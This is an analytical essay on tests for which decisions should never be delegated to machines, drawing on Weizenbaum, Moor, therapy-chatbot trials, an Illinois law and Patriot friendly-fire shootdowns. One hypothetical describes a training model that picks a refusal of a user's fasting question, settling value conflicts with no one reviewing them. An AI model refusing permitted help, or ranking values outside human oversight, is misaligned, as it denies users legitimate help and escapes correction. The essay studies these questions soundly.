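# Tests for which tasks should never be delegated to automated systems

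## What it means to delegate a decision, and what a test has to do

People delegate a decision to an automated system when they let its output take effect unless someone intervenes. Many everyday systems work this way, including spam filters, thermostats and the bank software that refuses card payments. Many people nevertheless believe that humans must keep making some decisions however good machines become, usually in war, medicine, the courts and policing. They tend to defend this view with broad principles such as human dignity or human control. It is unclear whether anyone can turn such a principle into a test, meaning a rule that separates the tasks people may delegate from those they may not, and that works for someone who does not already know the answer.

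### Advising, deciding and acting

Suppose a bank runs a program that scores each card payment for signs of fraud. If a clerk reads the score and then makes up her own mind, the program only advises. The program decides if the bank automatically declines every payment above a certain score, even if a person has to post the letter notifying the customer. A machine can also act without deciding, as when a remotely operated arm on a submersible grips what an operator at the surface chooses.

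The power to decide is also separate from the ability to decide, a distinction from Moor's *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). A spectator with a good seat may judge offside better than the referee, but only the referee can stop play. Delegation transfers power to a machine, which may have great ability or very little. A machine may also have the ability for years before anyone grants it the power. So proof that a program outperforms the experts is relevant to who should hold the power, but does not settle it.

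### Levels, stages and loops

Engineers needed finer distinctions than "automated" and "manual" well before philosophers took much interest. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 review of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the human does the whole job. At the next levels, the computer offers options, then recommends one, and at the fifth it carries out its recommendation if the human approves. At the sixth, it goes ahead unless the human stops it in time. Above that, it acts first and reports afterwards, then reports only on request, and at the top it decides both whether to act and whether to report. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but according to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, its inventors never meant it to.

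The step from the fifth level to the sixth matters most for delegation because it changes what happens when a human does nothing. At the fifth level the action does not happen, while at the sixth it goes ahead.

The ladder assigns one level to a whole job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the job into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. They wanted a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. The bank's program might gather and analyse with no human help while a clerk keeps the decision to refuse a payment. But they stressed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The clerk used to read transactions and now she reads scores. Formally she still decides, but if the score is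 all she sees, most of the decision has already been made in the analysis. Anyone who wants to keep a decision human therefore has to say how much of the gathering and analysing must stay human too.

Law and policy mostly use a simpler vocabulary. A human is *in the loop* if she must approve each action, *on the loop* if she can only watch and stop the system, and *out of the loop* if she has no role once the system is on. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) lists two related terms. A "human in command" determines a system's high-level functioning, while "meaningful human control" requires that the human have enough influence and awareness to shape what the system does and answer for it.

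Their own contribution is to distinguish the human roles that the phrase "in the loop" can obscure. They borrow from computability theory and model the human as an oracle, an outside source that a program consults at certain points. A consultation counts as a "real query" only if the human's answer can change which outputs remain possible, and the option of halting the machine does not count. If the program makes no real queries, the human's role is trivial monitoring. If it makes exactly one and returns the answer as its output, the human performs an endpoint action. If it makes more than one, perhaps with no fixed limit, the two have an involved interaction. A route planner can propose one route for the driver to accept or reject (trivial monitoring), offer several to pick from (an endpoint action), or work through the trip with the driver, from departure time to number of stops (an involved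 interaction).

A driver who must approve a single proposed route is in the loop by the usual definition, since nothing happens without her. Chiodo and colleagues' analysis puts her in the same position as a supervisor with a stop button, because all she can contribute is a refusal. The classifications differ because the loop terms depend on what happens if the human does nothing, while the computational scheme depends on what she can change. A law that requires human approval can therefore put someone in the loop and still let her change almost nothing.

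She may also stop doing the little she can because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Chiodo and colleagues list it among the failures of the human component, next to fatigue, stress and lack of courage. They suggest that trivial monitoring may be especially prone to it because the role is so passive, which is plausible but is conjecture rather than measurement. The underlying worry is decades old. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them.

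Better machines can make the problem worse. John Havens, who directed an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, said in an interview for Conn (2017), *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, that the most dangerous situation is when people hear that the system works 99% of the time and that they can just sit there. Over a hundred such cases, an operator who approves everything will be right about 99 times, so her record will hardly show that she has stopped checking.

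### Contingent and in-principle reasons

A *contingent reason* against delegation, such as too many errors or failures on unusual cases, would disappear if machines performed well enough. An *in-principle reason* would remain even if the machine never made a mistake. Voting gives a fairly clean example. If a program could predict without error how each citizen would vote, letting it cast the ballots would change no result, but most people would still object, because an election is supposed to be something that citizens do.

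Only an in-principle reason can justify never delegating a task. A contingent reason, such as a current limit of machines, justifies holding the task back for now, and nobody knows how long that reason will last. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what men and machines each do better, crediting men with detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* calls the list "obviously out of date", since sensors and computers now outperform people in several of the categories, and adds that no replacement has won general agreement, perhaps because machines keep improving. A 1951 rule that reserved pattern recognition for humans might have been sensible for a while, but it would have been wrong as a permanent rule.

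Ordinary people seem to have reasons of both kinds. Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, surveyed Americans about 940 occupations to separate performance-based concerns, which fade as technology improves, from principle-based objections, which persist regardless of capability. According to a summary from Poznań University of Economics and Business, *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, the 2,357 respondents accepted automation for about 30% of occupations today, and for 58% when they imagined AI that was cheaper and more efficient than a human. Performance therefore accounts for a good part of the resistance, but for roughly two in five occupations the resistance remained despite the imagined improvement. The survey cannot show that the remaining objections are sound, and it covered whole occupations rather than individual decisions. Still, 94 to 96%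 of respondents endorsed AI as a tool that supports human work, which suggests that the distinction between advising and deciding matters to the public.

Saying that a task should never be delegated requires an in-principle reason, but that reason isn't sufficient, since other reasons can outweigh it. A patient may have a claim to hear bad news from a person, but that claim may be outweighed when no person is available. Contingent reasons can also last a very long time. If a situation is so rare that nobody can collect evidence of how a machine would handle it, a ban based on missing evidence might last for generations.

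The thought experiment of the flawless machine also assumes that a correct answer exists independently of who gives it. This is true for fraud detection, since a payment either was fraudulent or was not, but it is doubtful for a vote or an apology, where whose act it is forms part of what makes it the right one. Whether such considerations carry any weight is disputed in moral theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* rejects framing the field purely in terms of risk, partly on the ground that some ethical considerations are not consequentialist, meaning that they do not depend on outcomes. Someone who thinks that only outcomes matter will find few in-principle reasons against delegating any task, and will read most claims of "never" as overconfident versions of "not yet".

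### What makes a test a good one

A test has to be usable by someone who does not already know the verdict. "Keep for humans the decisions that humans ought to make" is true but does not help anyone identify those decisions. Other failures are harder to spot. One of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute promotes, holds that "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The psychologist Joshua Greene pointed out to Conn that it is unclear what would violate this, since a human has in some sense handed over whatever an AI system decides. For example, a person controlling a walking robot does not choose where each foot lands, but has accepted that the machine will. Greene liked the spirit of the principle, but it fails as a test because it gives people no basis for choosing what to delegate.

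A test for "never" must also classify tasks, not just particular machines. A 2% ceiling on the error rate classifies machines, since a task that fails with this year's model may pass with the next. The test needs to classify tasks by what the decision settles and for whom. This depends on how the task is described, and the same event in the same vehicle can be described as "applying the brakes" or "choosing which car to hit". If a test does not specify the level of description, its users can get nearly any verdict they like by rewording the question.

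A test is *over-inclusive* if it forbids delegations that nearly everyone accepts on reflection. For example, the rule that no machine may settle a matter of life and death forbids airbags, which fire without anyone's approval and on which lives depend. A test is *under-inclusive* if it permits delegations that its own supporters want to forbid. The rule that a human must confirm every decision permits a system whose operator clicks "confirm" four hundred times an hour, which is presumably what the rule's supporters hoped to stop. The definition refers to supporters because otherwise a critic could call any test under-inclusive just by wanting it to forbid more.

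Changing a test to fit known cases better often makes it less useful for new ones. A supporter can keep adding exceptions until the fit is perfect, but a rule with a special clause for every awkward case is really a list of verdicts and gives no guidance on the next case.

### The problem of circularity

Anyone who concludes that the airbag is acceptable and the rule against it is mistaken, rather than the reverse, has to trust a judgement about airbags. Yet people wanted the test to guide judgements of that sort. If those judgements are good enough to check the test, it is fair to wonder why anyone needs it.

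The usual reply in moral philosophy is *reflective equilibrium*, the method John Rawls proposed in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* defines it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements in the light of relevant argument and theory. When a rule and a verdict conflict, we may give up either one. Nearly everyone is sure about airbags, so we give up the rule. Where the verdict is shaky and the rule has strong independent support, we should give up the verdict. A principle can also apply to questions on which a person had no prior judgement, and the encyclopedia's example is the moral side of generative AI. People therefore need the test because, once they have checked it against their firm judgements, it can guide them where their judgement is weak or absent.

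Rawls admitted only *considered* judgements to the process, those made by people who are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. He treated even these as provisional. The restriction seems wise for new technology, because first reactions to it have often been wrong, such as the worry that trains were too fast for people's souls.

A rule's agreement with a set of verdicts is weak support for it if someone wrote the rule to fit them. The philosopher Norman Daniels therefore added an independence constraint: the background theories that support a principle must draw on judgements other than the ones the principle already matches. Otherwise the principle might be an accidental generalisation, like a pattern in data with no law behind it. A ban on delegating some task gains real support if it follows from, say, a view of consent that people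 held before the machines arrived, but very little if it follows from a principle whose only merit is that it yields the bans its supporters wanted. Michael DePaul, another philosopher, thought the constraint superfluous, and critics suggest that a large enough number of cases would weed out accidental generalisations anyway. A test can use both checks, and independent reasons matter more when there are only a handful of cases.

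### The candidate tests

Seven tests recur in the arguments over weapons, medicine, law and policing. In their plainest form they are:

- The competence test reserves for humans whatever machines do less well than humans.
- The control test forbids a delegation that leaves no human able to shape what the system does and to answer for it.
- The dignity test forbids a delegation that treats the person on the receiving end as an object and not as a human being.
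- The irreversible-harm test forbids machines to settle matters in which a wrong decision would do grave harm that nobody can undo.
- The human-review test allows a machine's output to take effect only after a human has examined the case.
- The human-decision-maker test requires, for certain matters, that a human make the decision and not merely check one.
- The no-machine-evaluation test lets machines describe people but forbids evaluative outputs, which judge someone good, bad, dangerous or deserving.

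## The judge and the psychiatrist: Weizenbaum's ban and Moor's reply

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, rejected the idea behind the competence test in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may get some of them right, but that nobody ought to give them such tasks. His reason was that they would reach their answers "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He clearly meant this as an objection in principle, since it applies even when the computer's answer is correct.

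### ELIZA

Weizenbaum had himself written a program that people treated as a psychiatrist. ELIZA, which he wrote in the 1960s, held typed conversations in English. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied a therapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on Weizenbaum and ELIZA, describes how the program worked. It scanned each sentence from left to right, looked up every word in a dictionary of keywords, and applied a rule attached to the keyword it found. The keyword "everybody" ranked above "I", because people who speak in universals usually have someone specific in mind, so a sentence containing both could produce the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of?" Most replies turned the user's own words into a question. Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because it is one of the few conversations in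 which one party can pretend to know almost nothing about the world.

People confided in the program even though Weizenbaum had published its method. He was startled by how quickly they became emotionally involved with it and how intimately they addressed it. He wrote that he had not realised short exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Researchers now use the term *ELIZA effect* for the tendency to credit a program with understanding it lacks.

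The experience supports two complaints that are easy to confuse. The first is that the program deceives users, who respond to sympathy that is not there. Honest labelling might prevent some of this, although Weizenbaum's users could have known what they were typing to. The second complaint is about responsibility. Weizenbaum wrote in 1972 that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", which leaves people no basis for challenging it. Better performance would not answer either complaint, and a more convincing program would probably deceive more people.

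Both drew on a contrast between judging and calculating, which he took partly from the political theorist Hannah Arendt. She had described policymakers so proud of their rationality that they calculated where they should have judged. Weizenbaum, who had fled Nazi Germany at 13, thought a society that describes people as machines will find it easier to treat them badly. In Pörksen's interview *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, he refused to take comfort from the failures of AI research. He argued that measuring human dignity by what a machine cannot do makes the machine the standard for human beings. He also called debates about technical feasibility a losing game, so he did not want his ban to depend on machines remaining incompetent.

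### Moor's reply

James Moor's 1979 paper, the source of the distinction between the power to decide and the ability to decide, is largely an answer to Weizenbaum. Moor begins with ability, arguing that how well a computer can do an intellectual task is a matter for investigation, and that in 1979 nobody knew the answer for most tasks. Mathematics sets some limits. For example, no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But people seem to face the same limits. Moor thought that enthusiasts and critics were both claiming too much. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had announced in 1958 that machines would match the range of the human mind "in the visible future", while the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought further significant progress extremely unlikely. The record was mixed. A program called DENDRAL could identify the structure of certain families of molecules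 as expertly as the best chemists, but in most of chemistry it performed like a novice or worse.

Some decisions have *clear standards*: we can classify each one as correct or incorrect. If a gambler routinely picks winning horses, it hardly matters that he cannot explain how. Other decisions have *fuzzy standards*. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were "correct", so we check her reasons for individual grades instead. As standards get fuzzier, our evidence has to come more from justifications and less from a track record.

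Moor's example of a computer working under fuzzy standards is MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections, often before the laboratory had identified the bacterium. It contained over 200 rules, each pairing a set of conditions with a conclusion or an action. The physician answered its questions about test results, allergies, and the state of the patient's kidneys and liver, and it recommended a therapy. The physician could also request the reasons for a question or a conclusion. Experts sometimes disagreed about the right therapy, and in a preliminary evaluation they found MYCIN's recommendations acceptable 75% of the time. Moor claims that a physician could check the program's competence from its reasons without knowing its whole record, though he does not claim that 75% is good enough.

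Weizenbaum also compared computers to outsiders in a foreign culture, who must decide on "bases" that are inappropriate to the context. Moor replies that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting physician may treat the sick better than anyone in the community, and a computer that never catches an infection may still be very good at choosing drugs to treat one. He adds that Weizenbaum never explains whether "bases" means a computer's internal workings or the justifications it could offer, and doesn't show that either must always be unacceptable. A computer could conceivably defend its rulings with detailed precedents and an excellent theory of justice.

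I think Moor is right that Weizenbaum asserts the crucial claim without proving it, but his reply has two weak points. The first is that it relies on justifications when track records are inadequate, and ELIZA's users suggest that people are poor judges of whether fluent text has any understanding behind it. MYCIN's explanations at least cited the rules it had used. A modern language model can write a far more persuasive justification, but that justification is one more output and may not describe what produced the advice.

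Moor's other difficulty is that Weizenbaum had already conceded that machines might decide correctly, so showing that an outsider can be competent leaves much of the objection unanswered. Infections are an easy case, because a patient wants the right drug and has little reason to care who picked it. But even if a panel of brilliant foreign jurists decided a country's criminal cases more accurately than its own judges, citizens could still object to being ruled by people who do not live under the same law. Moor accepts that there may be good reasons not to give outsiders the power to decide, and this could be one.

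### Three dubious maxims

Having dealt with competence, Moor asks whether we should forbid competent computers to make certain decisions. He considers three maxims and rejects each with a counterexample:

- *Computers should never make decisions that humans want to make.* A computer that chose which shoe you put on first would take away a small freedom for no benefit. But people might want to keep medical decisions that a computer would make far better, and Moor thinks the lives saved could outweigh the pleasure of deciding.
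- *Computers should never make decisions that humans can make more competently.* Some work, such as prolonged space travel, is so boring or dangerous that it would be better to accept somewhat worse decisions than to make people endure it.
- *Computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override.* Suppose that computer-driven cars kill far fewer people, and that the accident rate soars whenever humans take over. There is then a strong argument for not letting them take over. (Human overrides can lower accuracy in parts of medicine too.)

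The second maxim is the competence test, so Moor has shown that the test covers too many tasks. It would keep people in jobs that nearly everyone would be glad to hand over. It also gives only contingent reasons, so it cannot show that a task should never be delegated.

The counterexample to the first maxim is less convincing. Moor treats the wish to decide as a source of enjoyment, to be weighed against other benefits. But a competent adult may refuse an operation even when her surgeon is certain she is making a mistake, and most people think she has a right to do so, whether or not she enjoys deciding. If a computer diagnoses better than any doctor, she has a strong reason to listen to it, but we would need a further argument to show that it may decide for her. So a narrower maxim survives: computers should not make decisions that belong to a particular person without her consent. However,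 that maxim applies equally to human doctors, so it is not really a rule about machines.

### The rule about basic values

In place of the maxims, Moor proposes that we treat computer decision-making as an instrument and use it wherever it serves our values better. This leads to one prohibition, that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or the priorities among them. His examples of basic values include human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth. We judge every other decision by these values, and by definition we have no further standard for judging the values themselves. If a computer changed them, say by promoting the welfare of computers at the expense of people, we would have lost the standard for calling its choice a mistake. Moor thought the rule would restrict computers very little, because people rarely change their basic values. The rule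 would allow a competent computer to serve as a judge or psychiatrist.

Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues that Moor's rule is impossible to follow because of the nature of values and how they are intertwined with computer decision-making. MYCIN's work helps show why this is plausible. Suppose that one drug is likelier to cure the infection and another is gentler on damaged kidneys. Any recommendation then weighs a cure against avoiding harm, and that weighting is one of the "priorities" among values that Moor's rule covers.

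A defender of Moor can answer that the people who wrote MYCIN's rules set the weights, and the program only applied them. That answer works less well for a system that learns than for 200 rules that somebody typed in. Moor's own paper describes a system that learns, Arthur Samuel's checkers program. Samuel gave it the goal of winning, and it adjusted the weights of different features of the board by playing many games, sometimes against itself. This is harmless in checkers because wins and losses show whether the weights were any good, but decisions made under fuzzy standards never produce such a result.

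Some developers now train chatbots partly on feedback from other models, which makes a good test of Moor's rule. In a simplified version, people write a list of principles that includes "respect the user's choices" and "do not help users harm themselves". The model in training writes two answers to each of 100,000 questions. A second model picks the answer that better fits the principles, and training makes the first model more likely to answer that way. One user asks how to fast for five days. In one answer, the model gives directions with warnings. In the other, it declines and urges her to see a doctor. Both principles apply and the list does not rank them, but the second model picks the refusal. If the principles conflict in only 5% of the pairs, a machine has settled 5,000 conflicts between human values, quite possibly without anyone reading the answers.

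Whether this breaks the rule depends on what "basic values" and "priorities" mean. On a loose reading it doesn't, because people chose the values on the list. But nobody chose how far safety should prevail over the user's choice, so on a strict reading a machine has set a priority among basic values, and its ranking takes effect unless someone intervenes. The same training run can be described as "applying the company's principles" or as "ranking freedom against safety". Writing the ranking down would not fully solve the problem, because "safety always comes first" would rule out advice on mountaineering, and any list of exceptions short enough to write would leave some conflicts open.

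The strict reading forbids far too much. If time and money serve anything we value, a route planner could not trade ten minutes against a toll. Moor would surely want to forbid a machine judge from giving mercy a little less weight every year until it counts for nothing, but the loose reading permits this as long as the legislature once put mercy on the list.

The best version of the rule probably lies in between. Machines may weigh values in particular cases, but people must be able to find out what ranking has emerged and change it. This version is usable and would allow the training method if the developers audited the results. It closely resembles the control test, which may seem odd coming from someone who rejected the maxim about overrides, but I don't think the two positions conflict. We could stop passengers from grabbing the wheel and still let the public decide how cars should balance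 speed against safety.

Moor closed with a similar worry. He held that people have a continuing responsibility to ask what a computer is competent to do, what evidence shows this, and why using the computer serves our values better than using a person. He expected economic pressure to discourage these questions. In one of his examples, a company announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only listed the 20% of staff with the least seniority.

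### Machine therapists on trial

Moor advised investigation, and researchers have now begun it for the psychiatrist's work. Therapy chatbots do only part of a psychiatrist's job, since they do not prescribe drugs or commit anyone to hospital. But if no clinician approves their replies, they determine what a distressed person hears next.

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a Dartmouth College chatbot built on a generative language model. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They randomly assigned the participants to Therabot or a waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), users' depressive symptoms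 fell by 51% on average, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%.

These figures are encouraging, but the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot does as well as a human therapist. The percentages also measure users' total improvement, without subtracting the improvement among people on the waiting list, who often get better too.

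A Swedish trial shows how much that can matter. Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026), in *Anna vs. Judith*, gave 102 adults with social anxiety disorder one of two AI-delivered therapies or a place on a waiting list for four weeks. Neither therapy did significantly better than waiting. Symptoms fell by 0.79 standard deviations with the psychodynamic version, 0.72 with the cognitive behavioural version and 0.54 on the waiting list. One month later, only the psychodynamic version did significantly better than waiting. This trial also came closer than most to full delegation. Encryption prevented the researchers from reading the conversations, and nobody monitored suicide risk during treatment, although screening had excluded people at substantial risk. Participants could flag a reply for a psychologist to review, but none did.

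Designing a chatbot specifically for therapy may not add much either. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults to a therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT or nothing for three weeks. Compared with nothing, both chatbots reduced scores on one depression questionnaire by a little under half a standard deviation. Neither had a significant effect on a second depression questionnaire, on anxiety or on well-being, and the two chatbots did not differ significantly from each other. The study was a small pilot, and only 39% of the therapy-app group finished all their sessions, so it could easily have missed a real difference. A meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found a moderate benefit for depression across ten studies (0.40 standard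 deviations) and essentially none for anxiety across eight.

Choosing a treatment is closer to what MYCIN did. The review *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* describes one structured evaluation in which a language model with access to clinical guidelines picked suitable next treatments for bipolar depression about as often as experts did, and made fewer poor choices than community clinicians. Other tests found substantial gaps in consistency and safety, especially over several rounds of follow-up, and the review does not support unsupervised high-stakes decisions.

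None of these results shows that a chatbot matches a good therapist working in person, and Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot work, does not claim that it does. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), he says that in-person care has no replacement, but that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. For many of these patients, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no therapy, yet the competence test compares the machine with a human even when no human is available. Applied literally, the test could reserve therapy for people who will never be free to provide it. The case for chatbots is weaker in an emergency, since the Therabot researchers warn that generative AI can become dangerous to users in crisis when no clinician oversees it.

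### Does it matter who wrote the words?

One experiment comes close to testing Weizenbaum's claim about "bases". Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, ran a nine-week online course in which some participants received weekly written feedback from a language model and others from human therapists. The researchers told participants whether the feedback came from a human or an AI, but half the time this was false. Participants had agreed in advance that they might be misled. Before treatment, people rated the course as more credible when they imagined a human giving the feedback. But neither the real source nor what participants had been told made a detectable difference to their symptoms or to their sense of working together with the therapist or AI.

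The trial stopped early, with 263 participants instead of the planned 480, and could not establish that the AI was at least nearly as good as the human therapists. The researchers had set a margin of 3.32 points on their anxiety scale, but the data were compatible with a difference of almost 6. Most of the human therapists were students in their final semester of clinical training, which may have made the AI look better by comparison. A licensed psychologist reviewed every AI message before it went out but never changed one.

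If patients could improve only when the words came from a human, we might have expected some sign of it here. Its absence is modest evidence against one popular argument for human therapists, but Weizenbaum did not rely on that argument. He had granted that the machine might get things right, so no trial that measures symptoms can refute him. When the researchers later offered to reveal who had really written the feedback, only about 20% of participants wanted to know. An admirer of Moor could conclude that most patients find the basis acceptable. Weizenbaum could answer that he had asked what people *should* accept, and that he had already learned from ELIZA how readily they accept anything. To turn his view into a test, someone would have to explain which bases are unacceptable without first assuming that machine psychiatry is wrong.

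### The Illinois law

Illinois has gone part of the way towards Weizenbaum's ban. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* became law on 1 August 2025 (*HB1806*, 2025). Only licensed professionals may provide therapy or offer it to the public. They may use AI for scheduling, billing, record-keeping and similar support, but they may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft treatment plans only if the professional reviews and approves them. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

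The Act's stated purpose is to ensure that qualified people deliver therapy and to protect consumers from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". These reasons are contingent, since a chatbot that had passed demanding trials under a strict regulator would be neither unregulated nor, in any ordinary sense, unqualified. Yet the rule is unconditional. Only an individual can hold a licence, and a machine may not talk to clients therapeutically however well it performs, even with a licensed professional in charge.

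Another stated aim doesn't fit either description well. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes a statement that the law also protects the jobs of thousands of behavioural health providers. That is an in-principle reason, and better machines would strengthen it. But it applies to any occupation that automation threatens, so it doesn't explain why therapy in particular should stay human.

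The exceptions also suggest that the legislature was mainly regulating a profession. The Act does not apply to self-help materials that are available to the public and do not claim to offer therapy. It is unclear whether a general chatbot qualifies, but if it does, ChatGPT could have much the same conversation that a therapy app is forbidden to have. If the legislature objected to confiding in a machine, the product's label should not matter. The definition of "licensed professional" also leaves out physicians. Psychiatrists are physicians, so the restrictions on how professionals may use AI do not, on their face, apply to the psychiatrist in Weizenbaum's example.

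A blunt rule can still be a reasonable response to contingent reasons. Testing every chatbot is expensive, companies change their models constantly, and a regulator may prefer a ban it can enforce. But a legislature waiting for better evidence would normally set a review date or describe what a machine would have to demonstrate, and the Act does neither.

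## Automatic air defence and the test of human control

The best version of Moor's rule came close to the control test, which forbids delegation that leaves no human able to shape what a system does and answer for it. Air defence is a good case for trying that test. Armed forces have let machines open fire on incoming missiles for decades, and few people want them to stop. Yet in 2003 one of these systems twice shot down friendly aircraft while a trained crew was operating it.

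### How the systems fire

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that protects ships from missiles and aircraft that have got past a fleet's other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. The crew's main decision is whether to switch on the automatic mode, because a close missile leaves them only seconds to intervene. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, a missile covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds. A sailor might press a stop button in that time, but could not learn much about what the radar had detected. Newer versions keep a human in the loop against small boats and helicopters, which are slower and easier to confuse with civilian traffic.

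Patriot is a larger, land-based system that the US Army uses against aircraft and missiles. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, a radar detects and identifies targets and sends the data to a computerised control station, which manages the launch. The missile flies towards a calculated interception point, which the station can correct by radio, and tracks the target with its own radar as it gets close.

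John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for over 35 years, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode it fires only after an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. A crew changes from semi-automatic to automatic mode by flipping a switch, which moves the system from the fifth to the sixth level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Operators can also abort a missile in flight, but automatic mode otherwise gives them few chances to influence an engagement.

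The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system that the United States built to shoot down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. There was little else at that height for Safeguard to hit by mistake, and in a nuclear war a wasted interceptor would matter far less than a missed warhead. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, and when the Army introduced it in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. But the Army later gave Patriot the job of stopping ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a human to take part in every step, and crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Hawley thinks that their apparent success made the Army complacent. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the risks of relying on the automatic mode, but the people he tried to persuade ignored him.

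### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. According to the British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew then fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

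The software applied its rules as written. It identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its programmers had set the criteria broadly enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met those criteria. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

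The crew could check very little:

- The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning. A reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the misclassification.
- All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, but the battery did not have the codes for it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

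The inquiry calls this last problem "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The term does not refer to the machine operating independently of its crew.

Waiting would have been the best check, because the board found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study of how the Army had handled the human side of the system, puts it at under ten seconds. Neither source explains the difference, though they may have measured from different moments. The crew could have called the neighbouring battery within a minute, but in ten seconds they could have done little more than follow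 the system.

### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before the system fired. According to Hawley, they left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but he either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, so his order caused the first available launcher to fire. With no ballistic missile for its seeker to find, the interceptor destroyed a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

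In Hawley's account the officers fired by accident, but in the official summary they meant to fire. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command found that one battery mistook the jet for a missile and notified the command centre, which also designated it as a missile. A second battery, nearer the front, then made the same mistake. Each report made everyone more confident that they were detecting the same threat, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

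The accounts have different implications for human control. If Central Command was right, several people considered the evidence and reached the same wrong conclusion, perhaps because they treated reports from similar equipment as independent. If Hawley was right, the commanders' standby arrangement restored human approval, but the order that gave this approval sounded like preparation, so the person giving it did not know what he was approving.

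### Two errors in eleven

Patriot performed very well against real missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted nine threatening ballistic missiles in the campaign. Patriot engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success. Hawley counts eleven engagements by American units, so the two against friendly aircraft made up 18%.

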